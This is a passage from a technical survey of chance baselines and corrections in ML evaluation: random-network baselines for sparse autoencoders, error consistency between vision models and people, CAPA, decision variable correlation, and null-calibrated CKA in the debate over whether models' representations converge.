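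The encoder matters more for interpretability, because the judge predicts when a feature is active and the encoder alone determines that. Both baselines with a random decoder have an encoder trained on real activations, so a score of 0.87 comes from an SAE that has learned something. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, and it scores much lower. If only 30% of its features score above 0.70, its average cannot exceed 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. This baseline still does far better than guessing, since a coin flip on 100 texts would almost never score above 0.70.

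### How the choice of zero changes a score of 0.90

The corrected score can now use either guessing or a random baseline as its chance level. Measured from a coin flip, the ordinary SAE's interpretability score is

(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 80%

of the way to perfect. Measured from the soft-frozen baseline, it is

(0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 23%.

The same calculation works for the other two tests. Guessing also scores 0.5 on sparse probing. Causal editing averages a score for changing the target fact and a score for leaving the other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing gets about (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

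| Chance level | Interpretability (0.90) | Sparse probing (0.72) | Causal editing (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or doing nothing | 80% | 44% | 44% |
| Best frozen baseline | 23% | 10% | −4% |
| Frozen encoder | at least 52% | 22% | 22% |

The 23% is approximate. Rounding in the two scores alone means it could be anywhere from about 16% to 30%, and the paper's main text gives the baseline as 0.88, which would make the result 17%. The maximum score is also uncertain. If the judge's own mistakes limited even a perfect description to 0.95, the result would be 38%.

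Both gaps may also be within measurement noise. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. The probing gap of 0.03 is below its threshold. The interpretability gap is above its threshold, but SAEBench samples 1,000 features, while Korznikov and colleagues used 200. If most of the noise comes from which features are sampled, the threshold for 200 features would be about 0.016 × √5 = 0.036, and the interpretability gap would be below it.

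In layer 19 of Gemma, the ordinary SAE scored 0.51 on the editing test and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, all close to the score for doing nothing. These similar scores are better evidence that the test did not work at that layer than that random features can edit facts.

### Tests on which trained models win

Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAEs from the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs from its random step-0 version. The trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and slightly better on auto-interpretability. They suggest that their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues partly because they used detection rather than fuzzing.

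Probes that could use all of a layer's activations, without an SAE, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Taking the random model's accuracy as chance gives the trained model a corrected score of (94 − 84) / (100 − 84) = 63%. Training made these labels easier to read from the activations, although the probes could already predict most of them from the random model.

The trained model scored better on another SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal, but the random model scored better on targeted probe perturbation. The first test starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. It switches off the gender features and measures whether the probe gets better at recognising the profession. The second test switches off the features for one category and checks whether only the probe for that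 category gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the random model's better score on this test may be misleading, because its probes start from a lower accuracy.

Chanin's May 2026 audit gives reason to discount both. In some settings, scores on the two tests fell as an SAE trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data that Chanin built with known features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal at the test's standard setting. Sparse probing did much better, as its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features it had room to represent. The trained model's win on sparse probing is therefore the most trustworthy of these results. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to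 describe.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which trained models did better than random ones. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The first result fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. Heap and colleagues argue that chess data differ from text. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is already close to a concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any one part of the input. A network therefore has to compute it, which a random network is unlikely to do.

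### What a random network keeps from its input

Critics of the random baseline can argue that its high scores are not a mistake. The texts contain real concepts, and a random network passes many of them on. If the input is a sparse mixture of directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, then multiplying it by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions change but the numbers z do not, so an SAE can still find features active in the same places. Heap and colleagues showed with artificial data that random networks may also make their output sparser than their input. They could not determine which effect explains the scores of random language models.

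On this argument, a feature for "small" in a random network is a correct finding about the activations. Subtracting the random model's score removes a real correspondence with a human concept, much as shuffling within categories removes the division between living and non-living things. A claim about learning still requires the subtraction, because the text and its tokenization already supplied that correspondence.

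The randomised versions differ in how much of the trained model they keep. A model with its trained embeddings intact retains some of what it learned, since training may already have placed "small" near "tiny". Step 0 or full re-randomisation is therefore the cleaner baseline for the claim that training produced a concept. Keeping the embeddings is useful for testing the narrower claim that the later layers add something to what the token vectors already contain.

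Some researchers now include such baselines in their studies. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three of their baselines on every test used to support a new design, with several seeds where possible, and judging the gap on each test separately.

A random network is also a weak baseline for some claims. A trained model could beat it by learning which words often occur together, without having any concept of size. To claim that a feature represents size in general, researchers need to show that it does better than a feature that responds only to "small". Such features can be found in both trained and random models.

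## Do models make mistakes on the same items as people?

A model and a person who each label 95% of images correctly are both right on at least 90% of them, even if they never fail on the same image. Shared mistakes are more informative than this agreement, because two observers who fail on the same images may be relying on the same cues. The standard measure is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare vision networks with people. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves.

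### Expected overlap

The calculation is the same as for "present" and "absent" answers, with "right" and "wrong" in their place. If two observers with accuracies p and q make unrelated mistakes, their expected overlap is

c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With c_obs for the share of items on which both are actually right or both wrong,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person gets 75 of 100 images right and a model gets 80 right. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be right on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the images and both wrong on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, so c_exp is 0.65. If both are actually wrong on 12 images, both are right on 67, so c_obs is 0.79 and κ = (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.40.

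*HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, estimates the chance level by simulating 100 responders for each model that have exactly the model's accuracy but make their mistakes on random items. Dividing the model's disagreement with people by the simulated responders' disagreement with them gives approximately 1 − κ.

### Sixteen networks in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues mainly used images that lack some of the usual cues to what an object is. Ten people classified 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, as well as 160 line drawings and 160 black silhouettes. The researchers also used ordinary photographs, but had data from only two people for these. They gave the same images to sixteen convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns.

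People were fairly consistent with one another on the cue-conflict images, with an average κ of 0.33. The networks' consistency with people was close to zero on these images and on line drawings. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 scored 0.068 and AlexNet, an older network from 2012, scored 0.080. Networks that did better on ImageNet were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

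The networks made very similar mistakes. The highest κ between any two was 0.793, and those two had different designs. CORnet-S, an additional network with brain-inspired feedback connections, had a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were "very likely implementing different strategies".

### How accuracy limits the score

Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 images and a person on 75. The best possible match puts all five of the model's mistakes among the person's 25. Both are then right on 75 images and both wrong on 5, so c_obs is 0.80. Since c_exp is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725,

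κ = (0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.27

No other arrangement of the mistakes gives a higher score. In general, if p is the higher of the two accuracies and q the lower,

highest possible κ = 2q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) derive a simpler upper limit that depends only on the gap d between the two accuracies: (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). For a gap of 20 points, this limit is 0.62, but two observers can reach it only if their accuracies are 60% and 40%. If their accuracies are 95% and 75%, the gap is the same but the true limit is less than half as high.

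In 2020 the networks were far less accurate than people on the altered images. The table below applies the limit to the average accuracies in each test.

| | People | Networks | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

On line drawings, a typical network's κ could not have been much above 0.08, whichever images it got wrong. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum its accuracy allows. The two near-zero results therefore add little to the networks' low accuracies. Those accuracies are informative without κ, since a network that recognizes 23% of line drawings is clearly not processing them as people do.

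The ordinary photographs allow a fairer comparison, because people and networks were both about 96% accurate. Geirhos and colleagues also found a large gap in consistency on these photographs, but the evidence is weak because there were only two participants and few mistakes.

The limit also complicates comparisons between networks. A network that chose shape over texture in 81% of cue-conflict decisions had a κ of 0.195 with people, compared with 0.066 for one that did so in 21%. The test counts the shape as the right answer, so the first network was probably more accurate and could reach a higher κ. The difference may therefore partly reflect this higher limit, and not only the network's apparently more human strategy of going mostly by shape, as people do.

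Geirhos and colleagues describe error consistency, measured by κ, as "disentangled from accuracy" in their main text, but write more precisely in their supplement that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". If two observers make unrelated mistakes, κ is about 0 whatever their accuracies, but otherwise their accuracies limit how high it can be.

An observer who is always right gets a κ of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes. A model in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) comes close to this case, with 96% accuracy. Its error consistency with two groups of people was 0.01 and 0.08, and the paper concludes that the model does not capture people's errors. But if people were right in 80% of trials, no model with that accuracy could score above 0.27.

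### Error consistency as copying

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a hypothetical model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some items and answers the rest independently. If the model and the person are equally accurate, κ is the share of results the model copies.

For example, suppose a person and a model are each right on 75% of 100 items, and the model copies the person's result on 40 of them. They agree on those 40 and, by chance, on 62.5% of the other 60, which makes 77.5 items in total. κ is then (0.775 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.40.

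If the accuracies differ, there is an additional factor. With h for the person's accuracy and m for the model's,

κ = share copied × 2h(1 − h) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

For a person at 75% and a model at 95%, the factor is 1.36. The model can copy at most 20% of the person's results, because copying more would include enough failures to bring its accuracy below 95%. Multiplying 0.20 by 1.36 gives the limit of 0.27 again. The direction of copying matters, because the person would have to copy 79% of the model's results to produce the same κ.

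When people are right on exactly half of the items, the factor is 1 for every model, so Klein and colleagues recommend such tests for comparing models of different accuracy. These tests make κ easier to interpret, but a model's accuracy still limits its κ. On such a test, a model with 95% accuracy can copy at most 10% of people's results, so its κ cannot exceed 0.10.

### How precise the scores are

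Error consistency depends heavily on a small number of items, and many studies have reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculate one with the bootstrap, taking the range of the middle 95% of resampled scores. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in earlier work.

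The estimates also tend to be too low when there are few items and accuracy is close to 100%, because κ is 0 in resamples where one of the observers makes no mistakes.

Klein and colleagues then reanalysed Model-vs-Human, a 2021 benchmark that compares 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered images. People were still more consistent with each other than with networks. But every network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the researchers consider the differences between networks unresolved.

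The difference between two networks may be reliable even if their ranges overlap, because all the networks classified the same images and an unusual sample can raise or lower all their scores together. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Its average rank correlation with the resampled rankings was 0.88 (Kendall's τ), which means that about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order.

The ranking is less certain in Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain that includes error consistency among its measures. Brain-Score does not store the networks' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated those answers with the copying model. A CLIP network remained in first place, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

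For future studies, they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. The line drawings and silhouettes from 2020 have 160 images each, far fewer than the recommended number of trials.

### Blur, difficulty and viewing time

A model can make more human-like mistakes for reasons that have little to do with its concepts. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures, reached a record error consistency of 0.31 on Model-vs-Human. One proposed explanation was that learning to generate images makes a model's vision more human-like.

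Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the input to a CLIP network, which does not generate images, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images raised the score to 0.37, about halfway between the previous record and the level of agreement between people.

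The participants had seen each image for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for human vision to pick up much fine detail. The blur therefore brought the network's input closer to what people could see. The network itself did not change, so the increase cannot come from a change in what it had learned.

How closely models' mistakes match people's also depends on difficulty. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much they reduced human accuracy. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. The ranking of convolutional networks and vision transformers reversed between moderate and strong distortion, but the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which was more human-like at each level. No model was nearly as consistent with people as people were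 with each other. But when the distortion was so strong that people could only guess, they were no longer very consistent with each other.

The human ceiling depends on viewing time. In *HumanVQA*, one participant's κ with the others was 0.63 and 0.51 in the two conditions with longer viewing, but 0.37 and 0.39 with brief viewing. The best results among 20 models were about 0.4, which matches the human level for brief viewing but is clearly below it for longer viewing.

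### Recent models on silhouettes

The grouping study by Athreya and Malladi includes a test that uses 80 of the silhouettes from 2020 and the same ten people's answers. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, who averaged 71.9%. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four models, all among those 34, reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493).

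This is a big change from 2020, but it does not show that Claude's mistakes are more typical of people than a person's own. The best-matching person had a κ of 0.616 with the group, and the margin of error for Claude's 0.589 includes 0.489. Claude's score is also likely to be somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 45 scores based on only 80 images.

Athreya and Malladi say that κ is something "that accuracy leaves free". They base this on an equivalent formula,

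κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − c_exp)

where the covariance measures how far the model tends to be right on the images that more people get right. They argue that accuracy fixes only the model's average, so κ can vary independently of it.

This is not true in general. The covariance is highest when the less accurate side also gets wrong every item that the more accurate side gets wrong, which gives the same limit as before. On these silhouettes, a model with 95% accuracy could not score above 0.24, about half the 0.489 between people. No model with accuracy above 89% or below 45% could reach 0.489.

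The tested models mostly avoid the problem, because their accuracies run from 36% to 85% and only three are below 45%. The table shows how much of the possible range some of the models covered.

| | Accuracy | κ | Highest possible κ | Share of the possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 0.85 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 0.62 | 80% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 0.66 | 55% |
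| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 | 0.89 | 25% |
| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.172 | 0.36 | 47% |

The study's main finding holds up. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 have almost the same accuracy (77.5% and 78.7%), but their κ values are 0.589 and 0.389. Accuracy cannot explain that difference, though chance may account for some of it.

The limit on κ matters more for the weakest models. BEiT has the lowest κ in the study, which Athreya and Malladi link to how it was trained. But it was also the least accurate model, so its κ could not have exceeded 0.36. As a share of its maximum possible κ, BEiT's score was almost twice that of ViT-B/16. This share is not a perfect correction, because the ten people disagree with each other and no model can match them all, but it does show that the ranking of two models by κ can depend on their accuracy.

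### Different wrong answers

Another weakness of error consistency is that it treats all wrong answers alike. If a person mistakes a bear for a cat and a model mistakes it for a book, they count as agreeing.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose misclassification agreement as a supplementary measure. It is Cohen's kappa for the labels the two observers choose, calculated only over the items that both get wrong.

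Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, change error consistency itself. Their measure, CAPA, compares the probabilities that two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question. If u and v are the two models' probabilities for an option, then

c_obs = average over questions of (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ)

where k is the number of options. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its probabilities. With ū and v̄ for the average probability each model gives to the right option,

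c_exp = ūv̄ + (1 − ū)(1 − v̄) × [average of 1/(k − 1)]

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The term 1/(k − 1) is the chance that two wrong answers coincide if each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two observers classify 100 images into four categories, and each gives one definite answer per image. Each is right on 60 images, and they are both wrong on 30. The three measures then depend on how many of those 30 mistakes are identical, assuming that each observer uses the four categories equally often in them:

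| Identical wrong answers | Error consistency | Misclassification agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 10 of 30 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.15 |

The middle row shows the values expected if wrong answers were random. Misclassification agreement is slightly above 0 there because its chance level is calculated as if a wrong answer could be the correct category. With 16 categories, this effect is negligible.

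Comparing the kinds of mistakes models make can change which model seems more human. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found that vision transformers had a higher κ with people than a ResNet did on cue-conflict images. But the ResNet was closer to people in how often it mistook each category for each of the others.

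The broader pattern from 2020 held, in that misclassification agreement, like error consistency, tended to be lowest when a person was paired with a network. On one set of altered images, this agreement was much lower between two people than between most pairs of networks.

Researchers have mainly used CAPA to compare language models with each other. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares models with people. Language models' estimates of how difficult exam questions are agreed much more with each other than with the difficulty students experienced.

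CAPA uses the probability a model gives each option, but a person gives only an answer. To apply CAPA to people, the share of people who choose each option could replace those probabilities. Unlike error consistency, CAPA would then not count two different wrong answers as agreement, but a difference in accuracy would still limit the score. For a model at 95% and a person at 75% on four-option questions, the highest possible CAPA is 0.29, only slightly above the maximum of 0.27 for error consistency.

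Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can also be 0 for a model and an exact copy of itself. This happens, for example, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question, because c_obs and c_exp are then both 0.58.

### Shared habits and decision variable correlation

A habit shared by two observers can also make error consistency too high. Suppose a test has ten images from each of 16 categories, and two models answer "clock" every time. Both are right on the ten clocks and wrong on the other 150 images, so their error consistency is a perfect 1. Kappa computed on their answers would not count this agreement as above chance, but error consistency corrects only for how often each model is right.

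Qian and colleagues found a milder form of this in the line-drawing results from 2020. Averaging over narrow classes such as dog breeds had made the networks favour a few of the 16 categories. When Qian and colleagues replaced this step with a classifier trained on each network's activations, the networks became more accurate and less biased, and their consistency with each other fell substantially. The similarity between networks therefore came partly from the method used to turn their outputs into answers.

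Their alternative, decision variable correlation, avoids final answers altogether:

1. Take two categories, such as cars and chairs, and find the direction in an observer's activations that best separates them.
2. Measure how far each image lies along that direction. This is its decision variable, which is high for an obvious car and low for an obvious chair.
3. Do the same for the second observer, and correlate the two sets of values over the images within each category.
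4. Correct for noise and average over all pairs of categories.

An observer who tends to answer "car" when unsure has a lower threshold for that answer, but this does not change the decision variables or the correlation. Accuracy also does not limit the correlation in the way it limits κ.

The method needs activations from both systems being compared, so Qian and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The average correlation between 43 networks trained on ImageNet and the monkeys was 0.29, while the networks were about as similar to each other as the monkeys were. κ, calculated from the same data using trained classifiers, showed a similar pattern, with values of 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 on average between networks and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

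These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that networks are far more like each other than people are, but support the conclusion that networks differ from biological vision. However, the results come from only two monkeys, and objects such as cars and chairs may not mean the same thing to a monkey as to a person.

A correlation of 0.29 also needs a baseline. Qian and colleagues applied the method to raw pixels and got correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys. The average network's correlation is 51% of the correlation between the monkeys, but it covers only about 30% of the distance from the pixel baseline to that level.

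## Does similarity survive correction as models grow?

Larger and more capable models tend to get higher similarity scores when compared with one another, even if one learned from images and the other from text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are all approaching "a shared statistical model of reality", because images and text reflect the same world. If human concepts also reflect that world, growth alone could make models' representations more like them.

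The main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Huh and colleagues ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then measured how far the two models agreed about which items lie close together. Agreement was higher for language models that were better at predicting text, and the highest score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

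### Two similarity scores

The score behind this result is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, the researcher lists the k items closest to it in each model and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

If one model's two nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog" and "wolf" and the other's are "dog" and "candelabra", the overlap for "cat" is 1/2. The overlap depends only on which neighbours are in each list, so the models can disagree about how close those neighbours are without changing it. Huh and colleagues used the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10).

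Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the items at once. In its common linear form, the researcher first subtracts each unit's average activation over all items. For every two items, the researcher then multiplies their activations unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives one table of similarities per model, K and L, with a row and a column for each item. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

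CKA = (sum of all Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √[(sum of all Kᵢⱼ²) × (sum of all Lᵢⱼ²)]

Unlike representational similarity analysis, CKA includes the diagonals of the tables. Diagonal entries are never negative, so they add to the score even when the tables are mismatched. The toy network with a cat, a dog and a candelabra has a CKA of 1 with itself. If the cat and the candelabra swap places in one copy, CKA is still 0.74, and it averages 0.70 over all six possible orders.

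### Why wide representations look alike

The chance level of CKA depends on the width of a representation, which is the number of units in it. Suppose two unrelated models each produce d numbers for each of n items, all drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X and Y be their activations, with one row per item and one column per unit. Linear CKA can also be written in terms of units:

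CKA = (sum of squared entries of XᵀY) / √[(sum of squared entries of XᵀX) × (sum of squared entries of YᵀY)]

With many items, subtracting the averages makes little difference, and the expected size of each part is easy to work out:

- XᵀY has d² entries. Each adds up n unrelated products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages n. The total is nd².
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries. Each adds up n squares and is about n, so their squares total dn². The remaining entries, roughly d² of them, behave like those of XᵀY and add about nd². The total is nd(n + d), and it is the same for YᵀY.

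Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

When d equals n, two unrelated models therefore have a CKA of about 0.5. The vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues compared had between 0.19 and 8 times as many units as items. At these extremes, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.89.

Real activations have a lower chance level than independent units would, because their units are correlated and most of the variation lies in a few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average over all shuffles as √(P₁ × P₂) / (n − 1), where P₁ and P₂ are the models' effective numbers of dimensions and n is the number of items. If each model has 8,192 units that vary mainly along 50 directions, the chance level for 1,024 items is about 50/1,023 = 0.05, compared with 0.89 for independent units.

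Width also inflates the measured similarity of representations that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations that share part of their variance. If they share half, the true CKA is 0.25, but the CKA measured on a fixed number of items approaches 1 as the representations get wider.

Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. For unrelated models, each neighbour in one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the other, regardless of the number of units. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Subtracting it and rescaling only lowers the highest score Huh and colleagues reported from 0.16 to 0.15.

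### Why deep models look alike

Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 such pairs. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of four scores would lie about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 384 would lie about three above it.

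Comparing more layers raises the highest similarity found by chance, though by less than if the layers were independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, the highest CKA between two unrelated models rose as each went from 2 to 128 layers. Deeper models are usually also wider, so depth and width both raise the similarity scores of large models.

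### Null calibration step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with the same procedure, which they call null calibration. For the highest score over all layer pairs, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every layer pair with the items correctly matched, and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, using the same new order in all its layers.
3. Recalculate every layer pair and again take the highest score.
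4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 199 times. With the original, this gives 200 highest scores.
5. Sort them from lowest to highest and use the 190th as the threshold, for a significance level of 5%.
6. Correct the original score for chance in the usual way, with the threshold as the chance level, and set it to 0 if the result is negative.

If the observed CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17. If the chance level were instead the average shuffled score, say 0.50, the result would be 0.20.

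Using the same shuffled order for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers. If each layer were shuffled separately, the scores would vary more independently, so their maximum, and therefore the threshold, would usually be too high. Step 3 is also necessary, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest result, unrelated models with more layers still looked more alike.

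The calibrated score depends on the significance level. If the threshold in the example were 0.54 at the 1% level, the same CKA of 0.60 would become 0.13. Calibrated scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same level.

Shuffling also requires exchangeable items, meaning that every pairing would be equally likely if there were no real correspondence. Frames from the same video violate this condition because they resemble one another in both models. There are then fewer independent items than frames, so the threshold is too low. Researchers have to restrict the shuffle, for example by moving all of a video's frames together.

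### Debiased CKA

For CKA alone, a formula can replace the shuffling. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) recommends a debiased version that sets the diagonals of the two tables to zero and adjusts the subtraction of averages to match. Unrelated representations then score 0 on average, whatever their width, though individual scores can be slightly negative.

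In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, null-calibrated and debiased CKA were nearly the same. The debiased version is quicker to calculate and needs no significance level, but only null calibration corrects for choosing the best layers. Null calibration also works for any other score with a known maximum.

### Vision and language models after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each score, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability:

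| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models are converging only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Most pairs of models showed no significant agreement on distances, even when measured with a version of CKA that counts only very close items.

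Calibration weakens the evidence from CKA but barely changes the evidence from neighbour overlap, which is what Huh and colleagues relied on. They report in an appendix that they chose neighbour overlap because their first attempts with CKA showed only "a very weak trend". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the trend as limited to neighbour overlap.

Although the trend is weaker, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled ones, on both CKA and neighbour overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the calibration result as a sign that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. That is plausible for the growth of raw CKA but not for neighbour overlap, where chance accounts for only about 0.01.

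Gröger and colleagues describe calibrated CKA as showing no systematic increase, but the correlation of 0.45 that remains is moderate. The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 when debiased CKA is calibrated is harder to explain. By a formula in Shi and colleagues' paper, shuffled debiased scores for 1,024 items typically lie within about 0.001 of zero, so calibration should subtract almost nothing. When Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA in four families of language models, its trends changed by at most 0.06, which conflicts with such a large fall. If the uncalibrated 0.65 is the better guide, a good part of the global trend survives a correction for width.

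### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues give the most detailed defence of global convergence, arguing that calibrating the maximum can itself remove a trend. The layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if the models match best in other layers. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
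| CKA of the best-matching layers | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance level of those layers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level of any layers | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Corrected with the layers' own chance level | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Corrected with the highest chance level | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The larger model matches human concepts better in the relevant layers, but another of its layers has many effective dimensions, which raises the chance threshold. As a result, corrected similarity appears to fall as models grow.

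Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families.

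The high threshold is right for testing whether a search over layers has found anything, because a large model can reach 0.35 somewhere in the search by chance. But it is a poor way to measure how much two models have in common. Choosing the layers in advance avoids the problem because there is then no search to correct for.

This doesn't establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large values before comparing models. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, with the average shuffled score subtracted, the trends for CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with this step, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This result covers one model family at one depth, but the trend reverses for both scores, so the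 local trend that survived calibration may not be reliable.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, defend a different kind of global convergence. For each model, they connect all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then count the links that two models share. This overlap generally rose with model capability even after null calibration, but the trend flattened as they required the lengths of the shared links to agree more closely.

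However, a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so part of this overlap is local. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but the evidence did not show whether they increase with model size.

### How fine the remaining agreement is

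Neighbour overlap may survive calibration because it measures something fairly coarse. With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and the tenth may not be very similar to the item. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) still used ten neighbours but searched for them in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

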